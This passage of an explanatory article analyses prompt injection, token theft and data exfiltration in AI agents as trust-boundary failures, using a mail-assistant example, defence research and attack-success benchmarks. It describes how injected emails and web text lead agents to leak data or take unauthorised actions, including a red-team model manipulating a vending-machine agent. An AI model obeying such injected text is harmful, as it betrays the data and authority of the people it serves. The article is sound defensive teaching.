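# Prompt injection, token theft and data exfiltration as trust-boundary failures in AI agents

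## Agents, authority and trust boundaries

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses calls to tools, receives the results and continues until a task is done. A tool is any operation that ordinary software can carry out for the model, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or fetching a web page. The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses the working description of a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. Unlike chatbots, agents take actions, using permissions that a person or an organisation has lent them.

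An agent often reads text from strangers while it holds its user's data and permissions, which makes several kinds of security failure possible. In prompt injection, text from an untrusted party makes the model act against the intent of whoever it serves. In token theft, an attacker obtains a credential that grants access to a service. In data exfiltration, an attacker causes data to be sent to someone with no right to it. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to secure agents, which it described as possibly susceptible to hijacking and backdoor attacks (NIST, 2026). *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive comments in response. NIST traces hijacking to systems that do not clearly separate trusted internal instructions from untrusted external data, a problem older than agents.

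### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding application carries out any actions, and programmers often call the part that runs the loop the harness.

A mail assistant might have tools to read its user's mailbox, look up account numbers in her financial records, fetch web pages, and send email from her address. The user, Dana, has received a message from her accountant asking for her savings account number. She types, "Please answer my accountant's question."

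1. The application assembles the context, the single sequence of text that the model reads at each step. At the start it contains standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant, descriptions of the four tools, and Dana's request.
2. The model generates output in a format that lets the application tell a final answer from a proposed tool call. Here it is a proposed call: the name of the mail-reading tool, with the accountant's address as an argument.
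3. The application decides whether to run the call. If it does, ordinary code contacts the mail service and retrieves the message.
4. The application adds the message to the context and sends the whole sequence, now longer, back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats. The next proposed call looks up the account number and the one after that sends the reply. When the model's output contains no tool call, the loop ends and Dana reads that her accountant has an answer.

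*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. Each new query repeats the previous prompt exactly and appends the latest items, and one user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. A stranger's email that enters the context early is therefore still there when the model makes later, unrelated decisions. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, but that version is derived from the same material.

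Step 3 matters most for security because that is where text becomes an action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) assigns the decision to run or refuse a call to the application. Which application decides depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and page fetching, on its own servers and usually feeds the result to the model before the developer's program receives any response. The developer can turn these tools on or off but cannot inspect each call before it runs.

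### Who holds authority, and who writes the text

A principal is a person, organisation or program on whose authority someone or something acts. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* counts a delegation, such as Bob acting for Alice in her absence, as a principal. The mail assistant acting for Dana is a delegation of this kind. Crispin Cowan defines a principal by its access privileges, as any active entity whose privileges differ from those of some component it communicates with. The threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack quotes this definition in *Threat Model Thursdays* on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

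The example has quite a few by either definition. Dana may read everything in her mailbox and her records and may write to anyone in her own name. The company that runs the assistant, its operator, writes the standing instructions and chooses the tools. The mail service and the records service each enforce their own rules about who gets in. The accountant may write to Dana and, because Dana has allowed it, may learn one account number. A stranger who knows Dana's address may put a message in her inbox but has no other authority over her affairs, and the author of a web page has even less.

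The assistant's own permissions are its four tools, which together let it reach every message, every account number, any web address and any recipient. It needs only one message, one account number and one recipient to answer the accountant.

The text that the model reads comes from nearly all of these parties.

| Text in the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The operator |
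| Tool descriptions | The operator, or an outside supplier of the tool |
| Dana's request | Dana |
| Account records | Dana and her bank |
| Messages from the mailbox | Anyone who has Dana's address |
| Web pages | Whoever controls the site, and anyone it allows to post there |
| The model's earlier output | The model, under the influence of everything above |

Applications label these pieces. In Codex, each item in the initial prompt has a role. Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the model should give the item, with system highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. But a role does not reliably show who wrote the text. Codex itself writes an item under the "user" role to describe the folder it is working in. In Anthropic's interface, the results of client-run tools return to the model inside a user message, in a block that marks them as tool results, so a stranger's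 email arrives in a message with the same role as Dana's request. Costa and colleagues note that the application eventually converts the conversation into one string. The labels may influence the model, but they do not constrain it the way a file permission constrains a program.

### Confidentiality, integrity and the boundaries

Confidentiality and integrity are the two properties to protect, and the definitions in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) are still usable. Confidentiality means controlling who gets to read information, and integrity means assuring that information and programs change only in a specified and authorised manner. Costa and colleagues show how to express confidentiality as a list of a piece of data's permitted readers, and integrity as a list of its possible writers. Dana's account number has few readers and few writers. A stranger's email has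 an untrusted writer, whatever its contents. If the assistant drafts a reply from both, only people who may read both may read the draft, and anyone who could write either could have shaped it.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties with different authority and therefore need to be checked. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Shostack defined such boundaries as places whose two sides "operate at different privilege levels". Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* adds that the check usually consists of authenticating and authorising the calls that cross, and validating the data. Shostack now prefers to say just "boundary", since some learners got stuck on the meaning of trust. In his blog post *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, he observes that people use the word for the location, for the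 policy that should hold there and for the system that enforces it. An agent can easily have such a location without a policy or a system to enforce it.

Dana's assistant has these boundaries:

| Where | What crosses | The check that the difference in authority calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Dana to the application | Her request | Is this really Dana? |
| Senders of mail to the context | The text of messages | Does the text serve only as material to read, or does it direct the agent? |
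| Web sites to the context | The text of pages | The same |
| Model to the application | A proposed tool call | Do Dana's request and permissions cover this call, with these arguments? |
| Application to the mail and records services | A call with a credential | Is the credential valid, and does it cover this operation? |
| Application to the outside world | Emails and requests for web pages | May this recipient have this data? |

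The fourth row is easy to overlook because the model and the application look like parts of one product. But the model's output depends on everything in its context, including text from strangers, and the application acts on that output with Dana's permissions. A runtime monitor is ordinary code that can allow or deny each call before the application makes it.

The second and third rows are harder. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line drawn through a program, with validation logic that lets data cross safely. Under this entry, a program violates the boundary when it mixes trusted and untrusted data in one structure. An agent's context mixes them by design. The University of Texas course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* therefore place a mail agent's trust boundary inside the context itself.

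Data that passes one check may still fail another. Shostack notes that validated data is trusted for some set of purposes and is not trustworthy in general. If the mail service confirms that a message came from the address it bears, that justifies showing it to Dana under that name, but it doesn't justify letting the message's text determine where her account number is sent.

Security engineers also classify the channels by what an attacker could do with them. A source is a channel an attacker can use to influence the agent, and a sink is a capability that can do harm or disclose data if misused. The terms come from the analysis of ordinary programs, where MITRE describes sources as origins of input and sinks as destinations where data meets external components. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies them to agents and argues that an attacker needs both.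 In Dana's assistant, reading mail is a source and sending mail is a sink. Fetching a web page is both, because the page may contain hostile text and whoever runs the site can see the request. The account lookup is neither, as long as outsiders can't write to the records, but it returns data an attacker might want to steal.

### Credentials

The mail service receives only a request, so it needs proof that the request is made with Dana's authority. A credential is data that a service accepts as such proof, for instance a password, an API key (a secret string that identifies a program to a service) or an access token. The word "token" here always means a credential; the units into which a model divides text are "text tokens". Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A thief who copies one has Dana's access to that service until the token expires or someone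 revokes it.

The model doesn't need credentials, because it only names a tool and its arguments, and a separate component makes the call and presents the credential. Having the mail service's password in its context would not help the model choose which message to read, and the password would spread from there. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages as places where copies can end up. In the design they describe, which their own company sells, the model picks the name of a connection and a trusted component attaches the credential to requests for that connection's address. In their test, an authenticated request to the code-hosting service GitHub succeeded although the code that issued it held no credential.

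Even the harness can work without holding a token. An early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service ran model-written code in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could obtain them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the replacement, in which tokens for custom tools are kept in a vault and a separate proxy fetches the right one and makes the call.

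This protects the credential but doesn't fully protect Dana. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that holds no secret can still invoke an authorised, destructive operation. For example, a stranger who gets the assistant to send him mail doesn't need Dana's mail token.

### What makes a failure a trust-boundary failure

Suppose a stranger's email leads the assistant to look up Dana's account number and send it to him. The stranger is only authorized to put text in her inbox, but that text shapes a tool call, and the application runs the call as if Dana had wanted it, without checking whether he is entitled to the number. This is a trust-boundary failure, in which instructions or data pass between parties with different authority without the check that the difference requires.

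The agent uses the same tools and data here as in the accountant's case, and in both it reads a message, looks up a number and sends a reply. Only the authority behind the disclosure differs, so nobody can identify the failure from the list of tool names alone. Anderson defines a security failure as a breach of the system's security policy, and the policy here has to include whom Dana has agreed to tell. He also calls a component "trusted" if its failure can break the policy. If only the model's judgement keeps the stranger from getting the account number, the model is a trusted component, even if it is untrustworthy.

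If Dana asks the assistant to delete old newsletters and it deletes her invoices, that is a mistake rather than an attack, because nobody with less authority than Dana had any part in it. Costa and colleagues note that models misread intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted, sometimes with consequences like those of an attack. Mistakes and attacks still call for different reasoning. The National Research Council argued that planning against malice has to start from a model of a real adversary, not a probabilistic model of nature. An error that occurs once in a thousand messages may be tolerable in a tool for tidying mailboxes, but an attacker can send a thousand messages or work out which one will trigger the error.

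Some cases involve both a mistake and a boundary failure. If the assistant confuses two accountants with the same surname and writes to the wrong one, it has mistakenly sent the number to someone who should not have it. If Dana's policy called for a check on recipients and there was none, a boundary also failed. The Frontier Model Forum says that measures against attacks may also prevent accidental harm.

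Misuse by the user isn't a trust-boundary failure either, at least while the agent is her own. If Dana has the assistant send abusive letters, she is misusing authority that she really holds. According to the National Research Council, technical measures can stop people from doing unauthorised things, but not things that their jobs entitle them to do. If the same assistant is used in an office, however, the employer becomes a principal with more authority than Dana. Her request to mail the client list to a competitor then crosses a boundary, and the employer may want a check at that boundary.

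For the same reason, text typed by the user is not always trustworthy. Costa and colleagues assume that it is, which suits a private mail assistant. In OpenAI's customer-service comparison, the user is an outsider who may falsely claim that a refund never arrived. The employer expects its agent, human or AI, to believe such claims sometimes, and uses other software to cap how much the agent can pay out.

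## Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text from an untrusted party that makes a model act against the intent of the principal it serves. The stranger's email that gets Dana's account number is one example. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) credits the name to the programmer Simon Willison, who in 2022 named the attack after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. "Untrusted" refers to a party's authority, not its character. Dana's accountant is entitled to one account number, but an email from the accountant that got the assistant to forward Dana's medical letters would also be a prompt injection.

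In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses "prompt injection" for a design flaw in which developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt and rely on a boundary between the two that the model does not enforce. NIST uses the term for the attack itself, in which someone inserts malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in. By David C's definition, Dana's assistant has the problem before anyone writes to her, whereas by NIST's it begins when the stranger sends the message. The definition used here also requires the inserted text to work, so text that the model ignores is only an attempted injection.

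### Direct and indirect injection, jailbreaking and error

Direct prompt injection arrives in the user's message, while indirect prompt injection arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a file. Direct injection is possible only when the user has less authority than someone else the model serves. For instance, a customer might talk a shop's support agent into a refund that the shop forbids. Dana could do this to her own assistant only by overriding the operator's standing instructions.

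*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 papers on attacks. Early work concentrated on direct injection, but most research on agents now concerns indirect injection. In 30 of the papers the attacker wants to corrupt what the system does, and in only 4 the attacker wants confidential data. The review adds a third kind, supply-chain injection, which works through the databases an agent searches or the data used in training. A hostile database entry is a form of indirect injection, because it reaches the model as text in its context. Hostile training data differs because it changes the model itself and may leave nothing suspicious in the context.

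In jailbreaking, a user gets a model to produce something that its developer trained it to refuse. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes jailbreaks, which are meant to produce severely unsafe output, from indirect injections, which can be meant to produce anything the user did not want, even a reply in the wrong language. Injection is therefore harder to test for automatically, since no single grader covers everything an attacker might want. The two attacks overlap when a user persuades a model to ignore an operator's safety rule, or when a stranger's email contains a jailbreak.

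An ordinary model error can occur without any text from an outsider, but it is harder to distinguish from prompt injection when innocent text triggers the mistake. Suppose a newsletter asks its readers to forward it to five friends, and Dana's assistant forwards it. The publisher was addressing people and wasn't attacking anyone. This is still a prompt injection, because the assistant followed an instruction in text from someone with no authority over Dana's outbox.

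### Three hard cases

Suppose Dana pastes a passage from a web forum into her request and asks for a summary, not noticing that the passage contains an instruction to the assistant. This looks like direct injection if classified by channel, since the text arrives in Dana's own message, but it is indirect if classified by authorship, since a stranger wrote it. Authorship is the better guide because Dana asked for a summary and never adopted the instruction. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this case defeats any scheme that labels everything from the user as trusted, because the stranger's text is mislabeled from the start. If Dana had written "do this" instead of asking for a summary, she would have given the instruction her authority, and the stranger would have deceived her rather than the model.

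Content that states a falsehood but gives no order is harder to classify. If a web page has the wrong deadline for tax returns and the assistant repeats it, the page has misinformed Dana, but the assistant has done what she asked. This is false information, not prompt injection. If an email from a stranger says that her accountant's firm has a new address, and the assistant sends the account number there, the email also contains no order. But it has determined where Dana's data goes, which its author had no authority to decide, so it meets the definition. NIST's wording refers to malicious instructions, so it would seem to exclude this case.

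The trust boundary therefore has to depend on which questions the principal has allowed a given source to answer, rather than on whether a text gives orders or makes statements. Wang and colleagues describe tasks in which an agent is allowed to let what it finds determine what it does, for example by following a configuration file or acting on an if-then condition. In those tasks, an attacker can change the agent's actions by changing the facts it reads.

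The hardest case to classify is an email that reads like normal office business. For example, a polite message mentions an audit and asks for the current client list by noon, with no hidden text and no attempt to cancel earlier instructions. This is an ordinary request if the sender is entitled to the list, but prompt injection if the sender is not and the agent complies, so nobody can classify the message from its text alone. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's guidance of March 2026 warned that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by pretence.

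### Why the model enforces no boundary

The markers that assign a role to each part of the context are text tokens like the rest of the sequence. The model converts each text token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these lists with information from other positions, using learned weights to determine how much each position counts. The model has no step for checking who wrote a passage or what that person is allowed to decide. David C writes that the model has no separate categories for data and instructions and only ever predicts the next text token.

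The assistant can't answer the accountant's question unless the accountant's email influences both the search and the reply, so a rule that removed the influence of untrusted text would not help. The application needs the model to use the email as information without following instructions in it. Distinguishing the two depends on what the words mean and what Dana wants, not on where the words appear.

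Prompt injection is harder to prevent because developers train models to follow instructions, and an instruction in an email looks much the same as one in a user's request. Natural language has no grammar that a program could use to separate the two in advance. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which models did not keep a usable separation between instructions and data, and neither prompting nor further training reliably fixed this.

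### Defences inside the model's own channel

The easiest defence is to mark untrusted text. The application wraps the accountant's email in tags, or alters it throughout, perhaps by putting a special character between the words. The model's standing instructions are to obey nothing that carries the mark. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made successful injection harder, and the method needs no retraining. But the mark is only one of the things that influence whether the model obeys the text. Wang and colleagues note that untrusted text can mimic trusted text despite such separators. Even if the application strips out every imitation, the defence still depends on the model respecting the genuine marks.

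Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by role, so that the operator's outrank the user's and text in tool results has no power to command at all. The training examples contain conflicts between ranks, and the model earns a reward for following the higher one. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an elaborate version, on which the company spent as much computation as on some of its largest post-training runs. It has three stages:

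1. An attacking model, GPT-Red, trains together with a varied group of defending models. Each exercise specifies what the attacker controls, such as an email's body or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure. The defenders earn theirs for resisting and for finishing their original task, so refusing everything does not pay. As they improve, GPT-Red has to find new kinds of attack.
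3. OpenAI uses the finished attacker to generate injections for training its production models, and keeps GPT-Red itself in-house.

OpenAI had already described automated attack-finding for its browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Detection adds a separate classifier that looks for attacks in the incoming text or in measurements of the model's internal activity. Anthropic runs what it calls probes in many of its products. They inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Lists of forbidden phrases work poorly because, as David C observes, an attacker can rephrase without limit. A detector that is itself a language model can also be vulnerable to prompt injection.

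Benchmark scores can also overstate how well detectors work. Narisetty and colleagues report that the detector Attention Tracker scored perfectly on standard benchmarks at ranking hostile text above harmless text, yet missed 69% of attacks on another test. A ranking score doesn't measure how many attacks fall below the threshold for flagging text. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks, but the detector may then also flag harmless requests, such as an accountant's question in an email.

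According to Wang and colleagues, many defences do well on existing benchmarks because they suppress whatever the agent reads, and few of the benchmark tasks depend on that content. When the researchers tested eight defences on tasks that required it, none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. The text-based filters were efficient but did not reliably protect against more sophisticated attacks.

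### The argument that prevention cannot be complete

The case against relying on these defences has three premises:

1. The model reads trusted and untrusted text as one undivided sequence, and nothing in its computation enforces the difference.
2. Whether the model follows an instruction in untrusted text is therefore a learned, statistical tendency. Training can make obedience rare but does not exclude it for every possible text.
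3. The attacker chooses the text, can learn from failures, and can design an attack for a known defence.

It follows that marking, training and detection can't guarantee that the model will ignore an injected instruction.

Current models process their input as one undivided sequence. Every developer's tests still find some failures, which is evidence that models follow instructions with some probability rather than always. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defences using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Most of those defences had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

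People draw conclusions of different strength from this. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". They claim only that such defences offer no guarantee, and they accept that the defences keep the success rates of some attacks low. The premises support this narrower claim. Even if training rules nothing out, a working attack may not exist for a particular agent and task, and finding one that does exist may take more effort than it is worth to the attacker.

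### Could a model keep the two kinds of text apart?

An obvious reply to this argument is to build models that distinguish instructions from data in the context. Two research systems, StruQ and SecAlign, do this in part. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved markers, and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the instruction part. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that answers the real request over the one that obeys an injected instruction. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for both systems. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Jia and colleagues then optimised attacks against each defence and reached success rates of about 100% against StruQ and 88% against SecAlign on one benchmark, and 46% against SecAlign on another.

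These systems separate instructions from information in the input, but keeping them separate during processing still depends on the model's learned behavior. A future design might attach an unforgeable mark of origin to every text token and carry it through the whole computation, which would prevent text from one source from passing as text from another. The model would still have to learn how to use the mark. Even perfect separation would not stop the email about the accountant's new address, which does harm through the information it supplies rather than by giving an instruction.

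### Falling attack rates

Another reply is that attacks now succeed much less often. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In September, Anthropic published a test of Claude Fable 5.1 on the same kind of work, with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, in two different scenarios. The difference is very large, though the attackers in the two tests may not have been equally strong.

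OpenAI reports a similar trend. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed a sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model of four months earlier, and only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on it. Attacks that imitate the model's private reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capability, which matters because a model that does less is harder to attack. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays OpenAI figures for the later GPT-6 Sol of 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect. Indirect injection, where the model scored lower, matters more for Dana because her assistant reads strangers' mail all day.

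The broadest comparison between companies comes from Gray Swan, a firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. It built a benchmark of indirect injection with model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. The version in Anthropic's September report has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, in which the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or an unintended payment. Gray Swan chose 1,804 contestants' attacks that had worked on several models, and measured how likely an attacker was to succeed within a given number of attempts.

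| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The test conditions differed, however. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without injection-specific safeguards but with Anthropic's general blocking classifiers, which pass some requests to an older model. Anthropic understands that the other companies' models ran as they are available to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, adds that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card.

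These attacks were fixed in advance, and the score depends on which ones are in the set. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September, the same model's rate was 4.8% on a set with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Narisetty and colleagues quote Gray Swan's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5 of late 2025, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with one hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ, which is about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for one hundred. The measured rate is slightly lower than this at ten attempts and much lower at one hundred.

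The likely explanation is that 4.7% is an average over easy and hard targets. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, leaving mostly hard ones for later attempts. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of the targets and no chance against the rest, the average for a single attempt would still be 4.7%. The overall success rate would be 34% after ten attempts and 63% after one hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would also fit. Similarity between attempts might explain the results too, since a near copy of a failed attack will probably fail as well.

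Anthropic's later results show the same clustering. In the computer-use test, five of 2,800 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, all in one scenario. The average therefore overstates the risk in most scenarios, at least against that attacker, and considerably understates it in one.

### A low rate is not a bound

A measured failure rate is an average over the attacks that somebody tried, and it can be far below a bound, which the failure rate can't exceed whatever the attacker does. Anthropic's coding tests show how large the gap can be. Gray Swan ran two automated attackers on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The second attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with extended thinking on and, in brackets, the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded.

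| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 went from 2.68% to 90.93% with no change in the model or the tasks. The lower figure was therefore not an upper limit, since the rate could be more than thirty times higher. The probes cut Opus 5's rate to about a fifth, but an attacker with 200 attempts still got through at least once in every scenario.

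In the stronger test, every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 row came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifier for dangerous cyber requests had sent about 64% of the requests to that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection. This is good evidence of progress, with two reservations. First, the classifier had already removed the requests it rated most suspicious, so the rest may have been easier to resist. Second, Anthropic says Gray Swan trained the earlier attacker against previous Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. If the stronger attacker worked the same way, it had not yet adapted to Fable 5.1.

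A success rate of zero should be interpreted with similar care. Anthropic's full set of safeguards combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In a browser test of 110 environments with ten attempts at each, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with these safeguards on, compared with 29 successful attempts without them. But the attacks came from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had designed them to get past the safeguards. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Results can also depend on the benchmark. The security company PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach*, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, as the only known benchmark on which attacks succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

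Anthropic argues that its coding and computer-use tests are deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the agent they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are fair reasons not to read 90.93% as a forecast. But an attacker can sometimes practise elsewhere first. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI-run vending machine in its office and a simulation to try attacks on. GPT-Red then attacked the live machine and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. The attacker's skill also matters. In the same set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, human testers succeeded in 13% and GPT-Red in 84%.

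An attacker also doesn't need to try one victim repeatedly. Anthropic notes that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, one of those emails would succeed on average, and each recipient would see at most one suspicious message. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the agent can do once the attack succeeds. David C advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker can use the agent's tools directly, and considering whether a language model belongs in the system at all if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

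## Code injection, confused deputy or social engineering

When a stranger's email gets Dana's assistant to send him her account number, security specialists describe the event in three ways. Some call it code injection, in which a program runs data as if it were instructions. Others call the assistant a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use authority they lack themselves. OpenAI compares the event to social engineering. Each description puts the fault in a different place and suggests a different repair. All three concern a single event, whereas *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as the first step of a longer campaign.

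### Code injection

The name "prompt injection" comes from this view. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, compared programs that paste a user's text into a prompt with programs that paste it into a database query. Most databases take queries in a language called SQL. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from an organisation that promotes software security, uses a query that looks up a customer's account balance. If a program builds such a query by joining pieces of text, a customer called O'Brien produces this:

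```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'O'Brien'
```

The database's parser, the component that works out a query's structure, treats the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the name. It then tries to parse the remaining letters as SQL and reports an error. An attacker who carefully chose the characters after the apostrophe could instead add a condition or a command.

The cure is a parameterised query, which has a placeholder where the name will go:

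```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The program gives the database this text first, and the parser fixes its structure. The program then supplies the name separately, as a value to compare with the names in the table, so nothing in the value can change the structure. Mr O'Brien gets his balance, and if an attacker types SQL into the form, the database only searches for a customer with that text as a name.

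Cross-site scripting and buffer overflows are similar to SQL injection. In cross-site scripting, text that an attacker supplies to a web site runs as code in another visitor's browser. In a buffer overflow, input too long for its place in memory overwrites data that controls what the program does next. Narisetty and colleagues report that web sites prevent cross-site scripting by encoding text so that browsers display it instead of running it, and by restricting where scripts may come from. Against buffer overflows, they report, programs check the length of input and processors do not execute memory that holds data. They conclude that recognising hostile input failed in these cases, while fixing the structure worked. OWASP likewise strongly discourages developers from relying on escaping, which means altering the dangerous characters in a user's text. Escaping is the defence most similar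 to marking untrusted text in a prompt.

On this view, Dana's case goes wrong because the application puts her request and the stranger's email into one sequence, and the remedy is to separate them. In 2022, Willison wished for an interface that took instructions in one parameter and data in others. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields for instructions and input, and that injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought such "parameterized prompts" were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the language model architecture of the time.

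Separate fields are not enough because the placeholder depends on SQL's formal grammar, a fixed set of rules that determines whether any string is a valid query and which parts of it are commands, names or values. The parser applies these rules before the customer's name arrives, and the database executes only what the parser has identified as a command. English has no rules of this kind. "Please send me the savings account number" has the same grammar whether Dana wants the assistant to obey it or only to tell her that somebody wrote it. *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) quotes a programmer who observed that the older fixes correct syntax errors, and that "There's no formal syntax for AI like this". SQL's rules also stay the same when a developer updates the database, whereas a new version of a model may interpret the same prompt differently, so the developer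 has to test every defence again.

A model does form some estimate of who is speaking. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in the tags for different roles and trained classifiers to recognise each role from the model's internal activity. When they then tagged text written in the style of a user as a tool result, the classifiers mostly identified it as the user's. An attacker can therefore imitate a user's style in an email even though the operator controls the tags. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2% succeeded where the classifiers registered the least confusion and 70% where they registered the most.

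Some researchers are trying to build the separation between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) applies a fixed rotation to the list of numbers representing each data token, so data and instructions differ from the model's first layer onwards. The resulting models separated the two better on a standard measure, even without special safety training. This protection is still weaker than a parameterised query, because the model may follow instructions in the data, whereas a database cannot run a parameter as a command.

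David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, because developers who know how to prevent SQL injection may expect a similar fix. SQL injection appeared in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

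The comparison also fits badly when outside text is supposed to direct the agent, since a database never has to execute a customer's name as a command. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a web site. If the recipe says to bake at 350°F, the agent should do so, even though a stranger wrote it. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as an indirect injection only if it comes from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's goal.

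This definition is hard to reconcile with another of their examples, in which the recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular one of the user's payment cards. Paying with that card serves the goal of buying the ingredients, but Siu and colleagues call it a violation because only the user may choose the card. Under their formal condition, however, an agent may securely follow instructions from any source as long as the action serves the goal, so the payment would be allowed. The email about the accountant's new address raises the same difficulty.

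SQL has a small version of the recipe problem. A placeholder can't stand for a table name or a sort order, because these are part of the query's structure. If a user has to choose one, OWASP advises matching the input against a short list of permitted values. Similarly, a developer could restrict an agent responding to an email to a few actions that Dana had approved in advance. The email could still cause the agent to choose the wrong action, but it couldn't add one to the list.

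### Confused deputy

A parameterised query doesn't check whether the person asking is allowed to see the answer. If Mr O'Brien types his neighbour's name into the form, the query is well formed, and the web site's own database account may be able to read every customer's balance. The input is parsed correctly, and the fault is in how the program uses its authority. OWASP warns about this case and recommends giving the application as few privileges as possible.

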